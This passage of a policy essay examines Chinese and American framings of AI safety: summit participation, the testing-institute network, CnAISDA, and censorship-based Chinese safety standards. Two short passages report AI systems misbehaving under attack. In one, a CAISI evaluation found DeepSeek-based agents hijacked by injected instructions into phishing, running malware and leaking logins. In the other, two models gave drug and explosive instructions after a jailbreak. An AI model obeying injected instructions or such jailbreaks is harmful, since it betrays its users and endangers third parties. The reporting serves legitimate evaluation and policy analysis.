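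In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government starts from the principle that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". The last term covers one-party states. Four objections follow, and none of them names a country:

- **Ideological lines.** China opposes drawing these to obstruct other countries' AI. This answers the idea that democracies should develop AI together and keep it from autocracies.
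- **Exclusive groups.** China opposes these on the same condition, that they exist to obstruct others. A club that merely shares test results would be acceptable, so Beijing would have to show that Gao's "core circle" was meant to keep others back.
- **Technological monopolies.** China opposes using these to create barriers and disrupt the supply chain. The complaint suits a market in which very few companies can make the best chips.
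- **Unilateral coercive measures.** Chinese diplomats use this phrase for sanctions that the UN Security Council hasn't approved. Here it fits the American chip controls, but China's own limits on rare-earth exports in 2025 would be hard to defend under the same rule.

These clauses mostly answer the selective-use and lock-in claims. China doesn't dismiss safety as a pretext in them, and elsewhere in the document it asks for tests based on risk level and for AI that always remains under human control. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* points out that these requests closely resemble British and American proposals of the time. China also wanted the United Nations to discuss a new international institution for AI, with more say for developing countries. The UN circulated the text as an official document.

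Another clause would require companies to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell AI to and strictly obey their laws. In a country that censors political speech, this ordinary demand makes censorship a condition of doing business. Within weeks Gao Lin, a senior CAC official, proposed that the Initiative guide the writing of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. That would turn a political text into technical rules, which Zhu and Su accuse the West of doing.

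### Beijing's own definition

Critics of Beijing say that it also wants the power to define AI safety, and that it counts political obedience as safety. China's domestic rules support this criticism. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released standards that list 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. A company can't legally launch a model to the public until it has registered the model with the CAC and met the standards.

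Alex Colville of the China Media Project studied sample questions that a main drafter of the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". He asked a Zhipu AI model about that democratization and got the answer that no such process existed. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 helped draft the standards, so foreign readers of the pledge may understand "safety" more narrowly than its signatories do.

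Observers abroad worry that other countries will copy these rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a related standard under which developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data. If more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, they must drop that source. Chinese models already comply with such rules. In a country that adopted them, an American company would have to build a special version, leave the market or censor its model. Google faced a similar choice in China and withdrew its search engine in 2010.

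Wong and Fedasiuk offer little evidence that other governments have adopted the political parts. They mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and they concede that Beijing's diplomacy may have been more show than substance. They want Washington to act because, they argue, countries that set standards can strengthen their technological lead and give their companies an advantage. Wang Lijun makes nearly the same argument for China, and a Chinese reader could cite Wong and Fedasiuk's version as proof that Americans see safety rules as tools of competition.

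Chinese officials have also connected safety with exports. The China Media Project reported that an expert commentary published with the CAC's 2025 safety framework said the framework would win foreign trust and lay the groundwork for Chinese AI to expand abroad. People can write a serious safety document and also hope that it helps sell models, whether they work in China or the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and how to reduce them.

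### China's reply

Chinese scholars answer that they are trying to break up a monopoly. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (roughly, "The rise of 'sovereign AI' in the Global South and China's cooperative response"), Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University argue that states need discourse power to keep others from monopolizing technical standards and rules. They cite Brazil and Indonesia as countries that gain independence and a stronger voice by directing their own AI development. On this view, a variety of standards is good in itself, and each government can decide what its chatbots may say.

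The government took a similar line at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi said AI should not undermine the diversity of civilizations, and the CAC's new proposal on AI agents had a section on "respecting diverse governance models". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Johanna Costigan judged that China's offers would carry more weight in countries without frontier labs, which make up most of the world. The worry about hidden values in tests also appears outside China. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026), from an Indian think tank, warns that benchmarks may carry ideological and political preferences into technical standards.

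The reply is a reasonable defence of China's right to make rules at home, but a weaker defence of the models China exports. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings of 4 June 1989, and Wong and Fedasiuk report that political slant remains even when researchers download a copy and remove its basic filters. A Brazilian user therefore gets the Chinese Communist Party's limits along with the model, which fits poorly with a policy of diversity. Costigan suggests a harder case in Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

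In *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Li Yan (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, lists the tension between ethical consensus and cultural diversity among the obstacles to agreement. Li recommends scientifically defined risk thresholds and safety "red lines", which are narrower than a shared philosophy of safety. Xi's Shanghai speech gives this proposal some support, since it contained his first known public reference to the danger of losing control of AI in particular. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wasn't sure he meant the same thing by this as Western safety researchers do. A threshold for hacking ability would at least avoid the argument over Taiwan, though the two governments would still have to agree on who runs the test and where to set the pass mark.

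## Which AI safety summits and institutes included China

The governments that meet to develop AI safety tests partly determine who runs them and what counts as passing. Chinese officials attended all four major international AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and China signed the declarations of three. But it has never joined the network in which government institutes develop their testing methods together. This looks much like the "core circle" that Gao Longxu predicted in 2024, with China welcome to sign general principles but absent from the technical work.

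| Forum | Was China invited? | Who went | What China signed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, from 2023 | No | Nobody | Nothing | China isn't in the G7 |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes, to part of it | A vice minister, scientists, companies | The declaration, but not the testing agreement | Britain wanted every leading AI country there |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes, to the ministers' meeting | Officials | Nothing, though one Chinese company signed safety commitments | China gave none in public |
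| San Francisco, November 2024 | Not as a member | No government delegation | Nothing | American worries about misuse of AI by China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | A vice-premier, scholars | The declaration | France wanted a broad summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | A vice minister, scholars | The declaration | India invited countries from around the world |

### The summits

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. China, like India and Brazil, has never belonged to the G7, so nobody had to decide to exclude it. The code still matters because companies report on how they follow it through a framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The framework came out at the Paris summit, according to Brookings'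 *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 G7 members were discussing a more exclusive idea, "trusted partner" access to American models, while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation.

Britain kept its invitation to China for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley even though Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw it. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that the deputy prime minister confirmed Beijing's acceptance a week beforehand, but said ministers would wait and see whether its officials turned up. Downing Street defended the invitation by saying that all the world leaders in AI ought to be there, the Guernsey Press (2023) reported. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Chinese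 Academy of Sciences as a guest.

Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day of the Bletchley summit. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading companies. The British government told Parliament that the summit's results included a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release. China did not join that agreement. Britain had argued for inviting China, but as host of the first summit it began the practice of including China in declarations and not in testing.

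At the Seoul summit, leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). China took no part in the leaders' session. Its officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. TelecomLive's *For the first time, India invites China to its AI Summit* describes this as China declining, so China seems to have excluded itself. The statement went further than Bletchley by asking governments to help identify the point at which a model's risks become severe. A government might refuse to sign that because it suspected a trap, or only because it wanted to spare its companies extra rules.

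One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary safety commitments that developers made at Seoul. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit. In January 2025, eight months after Seoul, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The department said that Zhipu's research helped modernise the Chinese military, a reason unrelated to whether the company kept its safety commitments. Still, a Chinese executive deciding whether to sign the next Western pledge would notice that signing this one had earned Zhipu no goodwill in Washington.

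At the Paris summit, China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing and signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain did not sign (ap Dafydd, 2025, *Paris AI Summit*). The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail and did not address national security enough. U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

India then invited China to one of its AI events for the first time, a summit in New Delhi. In Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025), Chinese analysts welcomed the invitation, describing it as a push to engage a major player in AI.

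Accounts differ on how much China took part after it was invited. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, called China "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. But Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026). Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, sat on one of the working groups and submitted detailed recommendations on the final documents. The delegation was probably small, but it contributed to the drafting.

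Eighty-seven countries, including China and the United States, signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). It was the first summit text that both countries had signed since Bletchley. It was easy to sign because nearly everything in it is voluntary, and the passage on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

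### The testing network

China's absence from the technical work is clearest in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the members reviewed their first joint testing exercise and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content.

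China's lack of a national AI safety institute is not a very good innocent explanation for its absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's 2024 mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", and Kenya and Australia joined without having an institute. Several Chinese bodies already tested models for the government and could have taken part on the same basis.

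In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described growing agreement among the members on the core principles of testing. They planned to continue this work in New Delhi, at the summit where Chen spoke and China signed the declaration. In July 2026 they met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference, and the UK AISI (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024.

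American officials have also been open about wanting to use the network to advance American interests. Before the New Delhi summit, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST also said that CAISI would push for sound measurement science. Any government's delegates look after its interests, but a Chinese scholar who believes that testing rules serve national advantage could quote the statement as strong support.

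The network has much less power than the Chinese worry would suggest. It does not set standards. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out that it had no secretariat of its own and no formal rules for admitting members when it first met. They hoped that agreement among the members would feed into the work of formal standards bodies. Gao feared that agreement would have this effect, but so far no country appears to have turned the network's tests into a barrier against Chinese products.

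Chinese scientists have had more access to technical work than their government has. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI helped write it. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. None of this would have happened under a common Western plan to keep China ignorant of safety testing.

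The record therefore supports part of the Chinese complaint, because Western governments have from the start kept China's government out of the meetings where officials compare testing methods. This exclusion is better evidence for the lock-in claim than for the pretext claim. Sunak brought China to a summit about catastrophic risk despite criticism from his own party, and he would have had no reason to do so if the summit had been meant to weaken China.

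### China's own institute

Three months after San Francisco, China presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The best account of its origins is the Carnegie Endowment's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

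They trace the idea to a small group of well-connected experts who saw Britain and the United States set up their institutes at Bletchley and wanted one for China. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. In July, the party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system. Months of competition followed, in which groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's national one. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one the government eventually backed.

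The result was a coalition of bodies that already existed:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number CnAISDA uses
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two research centres with government backing
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that tests models
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also belongs to the industry ministry and has done little on AI safety

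The leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet and, like Yao, has signed international warnings about AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, explains the loose structure in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She says a network lets everyone take part and share what they know. Singer and colleagues add a more political reason, that it spared the government from choosing a winner among the rival bidders. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

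The name combines "safety" and "development" as a domestic compromise. China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for equal weight on both, and a body devoted only to safety would have looked out of step with a leadership that wanted AI to revive the economy. The word order varies with the audience, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. The industry-promotion centre may be among the members to represent development.

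The word "safety" in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) may be meant for foreigners. Its website exists only in English, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. As of mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had over 100 people and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though several of its members did.

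The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris goes further than a publicity exercise required. It calls for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, and for early warning of systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Both the Chinese and English texts mention these risks, but only the English mentions "thresholds" for the warnings. The document also puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and gives safety institutes a supporting role in sharing methods. China usually prefers this arrangement, but CnAISDA's existence shows that Beijing was also willing to work outside the UN.

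CnAISDA gave China the counterpart it had lacked in November 2024, but the network's membership stayed the same. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, so American institutions had to be more careful about working with one of CnAISDA's main members. However, Singer and colleagues describe no attempt by CnAISDA to join the network, and by then the American institute's own future was in doubt. It would therefore be wrong to treat China's absence as a Western rejection of a Chinese application.

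### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu announced CnAISDA on a panel in Paris on 10 February 2025, sitting beside Bengio. She thanked him for his "very, very long" safety report, about 400 pages in Chinese, and said she hadn't finished it. She also joked about the name of the AI Safety Institute, saying that China already had plenty of institutes and had preferred a word that suggested working together. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* presents the exchange as heated. Tsinghua's account calls it a lively discussion and says she praised a sentence in the report stating that the outcome of AI depends on the decisions of societies and governments.

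Their real disagreement was over open-source models. Fu said that faults are easier to find and fix when people can see how a system works, and that the secrecy of the big American companies made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse an open model, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Both concerns were valid, since outsiders can study an open model closely but nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it. Fu's position also suited Chinese companies, most of which favour open release. She gave them a little too much credit for openness, since DeepSeek had published its model's weights but not its training data.

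In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu divides Chinese concerns into present-day harms from AI applications and future risks from more advanced systems. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She adds geopolitical interference as a third safety concern, and argues that years of American efforts to block China's technology have damaged cooperation.

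Fu's argument differs from the one in the Huanqiu commentary. She says that containing China makes a real danger worse, because the two countries with the most advanced AI can't work on it together. She does not accuse Western scientists of inventing the danger. Her argument has some force, but it is also convenient for China, because if rivalry is a safety problem, lifting the chip controls becomes a safety measure. She names no Chinese action that might have added to the distrust.

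She was more candid on stage than in print. The BBC quoted her as saying the Chinese "move faster" than the West "but it's full of problems", a remark that appears in neither the Tsinghua account nor her article.

### Reasons for keeping China out

Western governments have rarely explained in detail why China can't join the testing network. Adan and colleagues, who wanted to find a way to include China, set out the likely reasons just before the San Francisco meeting.

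Security is the most serious concern. Institutes test how well a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and an adversary may learn from the results what to try. The techniques that testers use to draw out a model's hidden abilities can also help someone build a stronger one. Trust is another concern, because Washington had accused China of misusing AI, and members would not want to end up working with Beijing on matters involving human rights. Finally, American companies let the British and American institutes examine models before release, and they might stop if they thought the details would reach competitors. American fears about this have grown since the security agencies alleged industrial-scale distillation in September 2026.

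The last reason is weaker than it looks. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing company secrets even among the network's existing members, some of which have poorer cybersecurity than Britain and the United States. If the British and American institutes keep those secrets to themselves, a Chinese member would not see them either.

The security argument is sound for dangerous test results, but it doesn't cover everything the network does. Adan and colleagues write that members could share, at very low risk, information such as which models to test, what to test them for and what counts as an AI incident. Chinese scholars of discourse power care most about these questions. A government worried only about security could admit China to sessions on them and keep it out of the sensitive ones, as Britain did at Bletchley.

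Chinese writers have answered some of these charges. Fu responds to the charge of untrustworthiness by saying that Chinese companies publish their models while American ones hide theirs. The commerce ministry and Xiao Qian say that American companies use distillation too. Chinese writers say less about espionage. Neither Fu's article nor the CnAISDA document proposes a way to protect secrets during joint work, even though some Chinese experts also fear espionage if Americans test Chinese models.

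Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise: China could become a non-voting associate member, or Chinese universities and laboratories could attend particular working groups as observers. Raimondo had hinted at something similar when she spoke of inviting Chinese scientists to San Francisco. Beijing would probably find the observer option easier to accept. Its 2023 Initiative starts from equal rights for all countries, so it would be awkward for China to be a non-voting member of a body where Kenya has a vote.

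## How Chinese commentary changed when Washington turned from safety to dominance

By the summer after the San Francisco meeting, the American government had largely switched from talking about AI safety to talking about dominance. The change allows a test of part of the Chinese suspicion. If Washington needed safety language to hold China back, the restrictions should have eased once it dropped that language, and Chinese critics should have had less to complain about.

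### From safety to dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the release to defend the revocation. Transformer quoted him as saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

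Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and told them to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that obstructed the new policy.

At the Paris summit on 11 February, Vance told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted by the GitHub user lmmx (2025), shows that he also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect the company more than the public. Xiao Qian later expressed a similar suspicion about Anthropic.

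Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to block adversaries from gaining dangerous AI capabilities. He didn't name China, but he warned about cheap, subsidised 5G equipment and, according to The American Bazaar, accused "authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He played down safety and promised to restrict China in the same speech, which weakens the view that Washington needs safety talk as a cover for containment.

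On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". An American cabinet member was therefore claiming that American policy had used national security as a pretext.

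CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with companies and test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also wanted it to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and resist burdensome foreign rules. The last task he gave it was to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", which Chinese scholars of discourse power had been warning about for years.

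The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed on 23 July and opens with a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes through the details. The administration wanted to explore location checks on exported chips and to control the component systems of chipmaking machines. It threatened tariffs on allies that sold China what American companies couldn't. It also told CAISI to test whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

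The plan keeps much of the earlier safety work under other names. It includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, preparations for AI incidents, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Michael Depp of CNAS thought Washington had been sceptical of global AI rules for some time, and called the plan's position on them a "rhetorical doubling down". His colleague Janet Egan saw a bigger change in trade policy. She wrote that Biden had relied heavily on restricting chip exports, while Trump wanted the world to buy American technology.

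### The DeepSeek evaluation

At the end of September 2025, CAISI published the kind of test the plan had ordered. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the test, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The most useful results concern agents, models that carry out tasks such as handling email or running programs. The testers gave agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. A company thinking of giving a DeepSeek agent access to its email ought to know this, whatever the testers' motives.

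Other results were closer to a sales comparison. One American model did similar work for 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate party narratives as the American ones. That matters in a product people use to look things up, but it is a different kind of problem from a hijacked agent.

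Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Divyansh Kaushik, a Washington consultant, compared Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids" in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Huawei is the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the US had urged its allies to avoid.

CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far. According to NIST, it came within seven percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public programming benchmark but trailed by 34 points on a private one that CAISI had built. Keeping a test private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means that sceptical Chinese engineers can't rerun it and have to trust an agency whose minister describes its work as a contest with adversaries.

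### What Chinese writers said before and after

Before Washington turned from safety to dominance, Chinese commentators complained about Western safety work itself. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi criticized safety rules in 2023, and Gao Longxu criticized safety tests in 2024. None of them went as far as calling safety a pretext for containing China.

By March 2025 the target of Chinese commentary had changed. In *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (Global Times, 2025), Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily, attacked an Economist article about AI in warfare and similar talk from Pentagon officials. He attributed both to a Cold War mentality and American fear of losing technological leadership, and he expected the new embargoes to end up in a museum beside the archives of CoCom. Ding also argued that Americans who imagine China fighting with AI reveal how they would use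 it themselves, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone who has ever worried about a weapon.

Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) came out three weeks later. Washington had just added 80 companies to its export control list, over 50 of them based in China, for seeking technology with military uses. American intelligence agencies had also reported that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. The columnist summed up Washington's logic as "China must not lead", and Lü Xiang, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said America was panicking.

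The column treats the intelligence report as part of a campaign against China, but the 2030 date comes from Beijing. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, as *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) notes. Neither Global Times article says that Washington was using AI safety as a cover. Washington had stopped talking about AI safety, and both writers argued on other grounds that it was trying to contain China.

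The July action plan gave Chinese writers a better opportunity to criticise Washington, because Premier Li Qiang presented China's own plan for global AI governance in Shanghai a few days later. Li complained that governance was still fragmented, as Cairns reported in *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*. The Chinese plan used the word "global" 20 times and "international" 16 times, according to an admiring article on LINE Today, though such counts prove very little. A commentator on the Chinese portal Dzwww called the American plan "irresponsible" and "zero-sum", and complained that it would not "save humanity from runaway AI".

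In that last complaint, the Dzwww commentator blamed Americans for neglecting safety, whereas Gao had worried that they would use it against China.

By the summer of 2026 the praise for China had become much louder. Global Times published articles such as *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) through PR Newswire, which distributes press releases to foreign media, so it was plainly writing for foreigners. In August the China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models.

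Chinese critics adapted their accusations to whatever Americans were saying, but their underlying explanation changed very little. They continued to say that America feared losing its lead, that it was refighting the Cold War, and that blockades would only push China to develop its own technology. When Amodei combined safety with chip limits in September 2026, Huanqiu accused him of a hidden agenda within a day.

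American policy had stayed fairly constant. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in 2022 and Trump wanted "dominance" in 2025. Someone who believed both men could reach the Chinese conclusion without paranoia, although a theory that survives every change in the evidence deserves suspicion. These few articles, several of them from one newspaper, show how the argument changed but not how many people in China accepted it.

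### China as the responsible power

Some Western analysts think Beijing was simply being opportunistic. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes China's plan as the latest step in a years-long strategy to dominate AI governance. Alex Colville of the China Media Project expects "China first, not safety first". He was replying to an opinion article in *Nature* that praised China as the world leader in AI governance, so Beijing's message had clearly won some support abroad.

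Colville's best evidence is that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both gave his team working instructions for making drugs and explosives when the team used a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. This agrees with CAISI's results, which are harder to dismiss as an American invention because Colville doesn't work for the American government. He also points out that making open models safer would probably make them less accessible, while Xi has promised the world more open-source cooperation.

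Colville also gives the example of a bike-hire company that had moved into self-driving cars. It announced plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027, although an industry insider said it couldn't have gathered enough driving data in six months. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. Colville connects the accident to a wider pattern in which local officials under pressure for growth neglect safety rules, though a single accident is weak evidence about a national policy.

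Chinese leaders were calling for AI safety measures before 2025. Xi asked for AI that stays under human control in October 2023, and party leaders called for a safety oversight system in July 2024, when the United States still had a safety institute. Beijing also imposed testing and registration rules on its own companies, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about its image abroad.

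Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher and severe critic of Beijing, accepts that the Chinese government can act quickly against harmful products, such as chatbots designed to make people emotionally dependent. She also mentions a Chinese court that ruled against a company for firing a worker because AI had taken over his job. But she reports that officials count the party's own security as part of AI safety, and that they have censored articles asking for access to foreign AI tools and others warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Chinese readers therefore see the praise of China's responsible approach with much of the criticism removed.

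China's concern about AI safety seems to be older and more serious than the sceptics allow, though it is partly about political control. The sceptics have a stronger case about the publicity. Washington's shift made Beijing look better by comparison, and Chinese media made the most of it. The contrast was also exaggerated. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that the two countries' strategies are converging despite their opposite rhetoric, with both governments hurrying to spread AI through their economies.

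### Did the restrictions ease?

| Period | Safety language in Washington | Main changes for China |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Mostly gone | Tighter: more Chinese companies on the export list, licences for the H20 |
| May–July 2025 | Mostly gone | Looser: H20 sales allowed again |
| January 2026 | Mostly gone | Looser: licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Partly back | Tighter: limits on renting chips abroad |

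Restrictions on chips eased for a while, and in early 2026 Chinese companies could apply to buy much better chips than they could a year earlier. But the limits on chipmaking machines stayed in place, and the action plan called for more limits on them.

Trade bargaining, such as the exchange of H20 sales for magnets, explains the easing of restrictions better than Washington's turn away from safety does. China's hold on rare earths would have given it the same leverage over an administration that cared deeply about safety. The last three rows do fit the view that safety concerns drive containment, since the restrictions loosened without safety language and tightened when it returned. The first row doesn't fit, because Washington tightened the rules within weeks of Vance's speech, and the Commerce Department gave no AI safety reason for the tightening in November 2026.

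There is a further problem with the test. In dropping safety, officials gave up an argument they had hardly used for the chip controls.

Transformer suggests that each administration's chip policy depended partly on how soon it expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). After ChatGPT came out, important people in the Biden administration began to think it might arrive soon and that whoever built it first could gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by controlling chip exports. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that it was close. They thought winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which gave them a reason to sell chips.

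If that account is right, fear of very powerful AI did contribute to containment, which is the best support the episode gives the Chinese suspicion. But on that account, officials who wanted to keep the technology from a rival sincerely believed it was about to become enormously powerful, and officials who didn't believe this were more willing to trade. The claim that safety was a pretext requires the first group to have been pretending. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI also has a reason to restrain American labs, not only Chinese ones.

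The events of 2025 suggest that Washington doesn't need safety language to restrict China. Someone who believes safety was a pretext could reply that governments discard pretexts they no longer need. The events can't rule this out, because they reveal little about what Biden's officials privately thought. But if, as this reply implies, Washington will restrict China under any label, turning down a safety agreement does nothing to protect China from restrictions.

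The change of language also failed to reassure people in China who wanted stronger safeguards. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the action plan came out. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about the race for dominance, made things very hard for those arguing for guardrails in China.

### Washington's partial return

Safety returned unevenly to American politics in 2026. That spring, while Washington was considering official AI talks with China, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". His statement gave Chinese scholars strong support for the lock-in claim.

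On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later he and Xi agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. But within a week of agreeing to the dialogue with Xi, he also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

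Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful handling, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The accord has had some practical effect. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

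When journalists asked about the American habit of calling AI "super intelligence", a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded calmly. The spokesperson said China respected the choice of term and that the two sides could talk more and look for consensus, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

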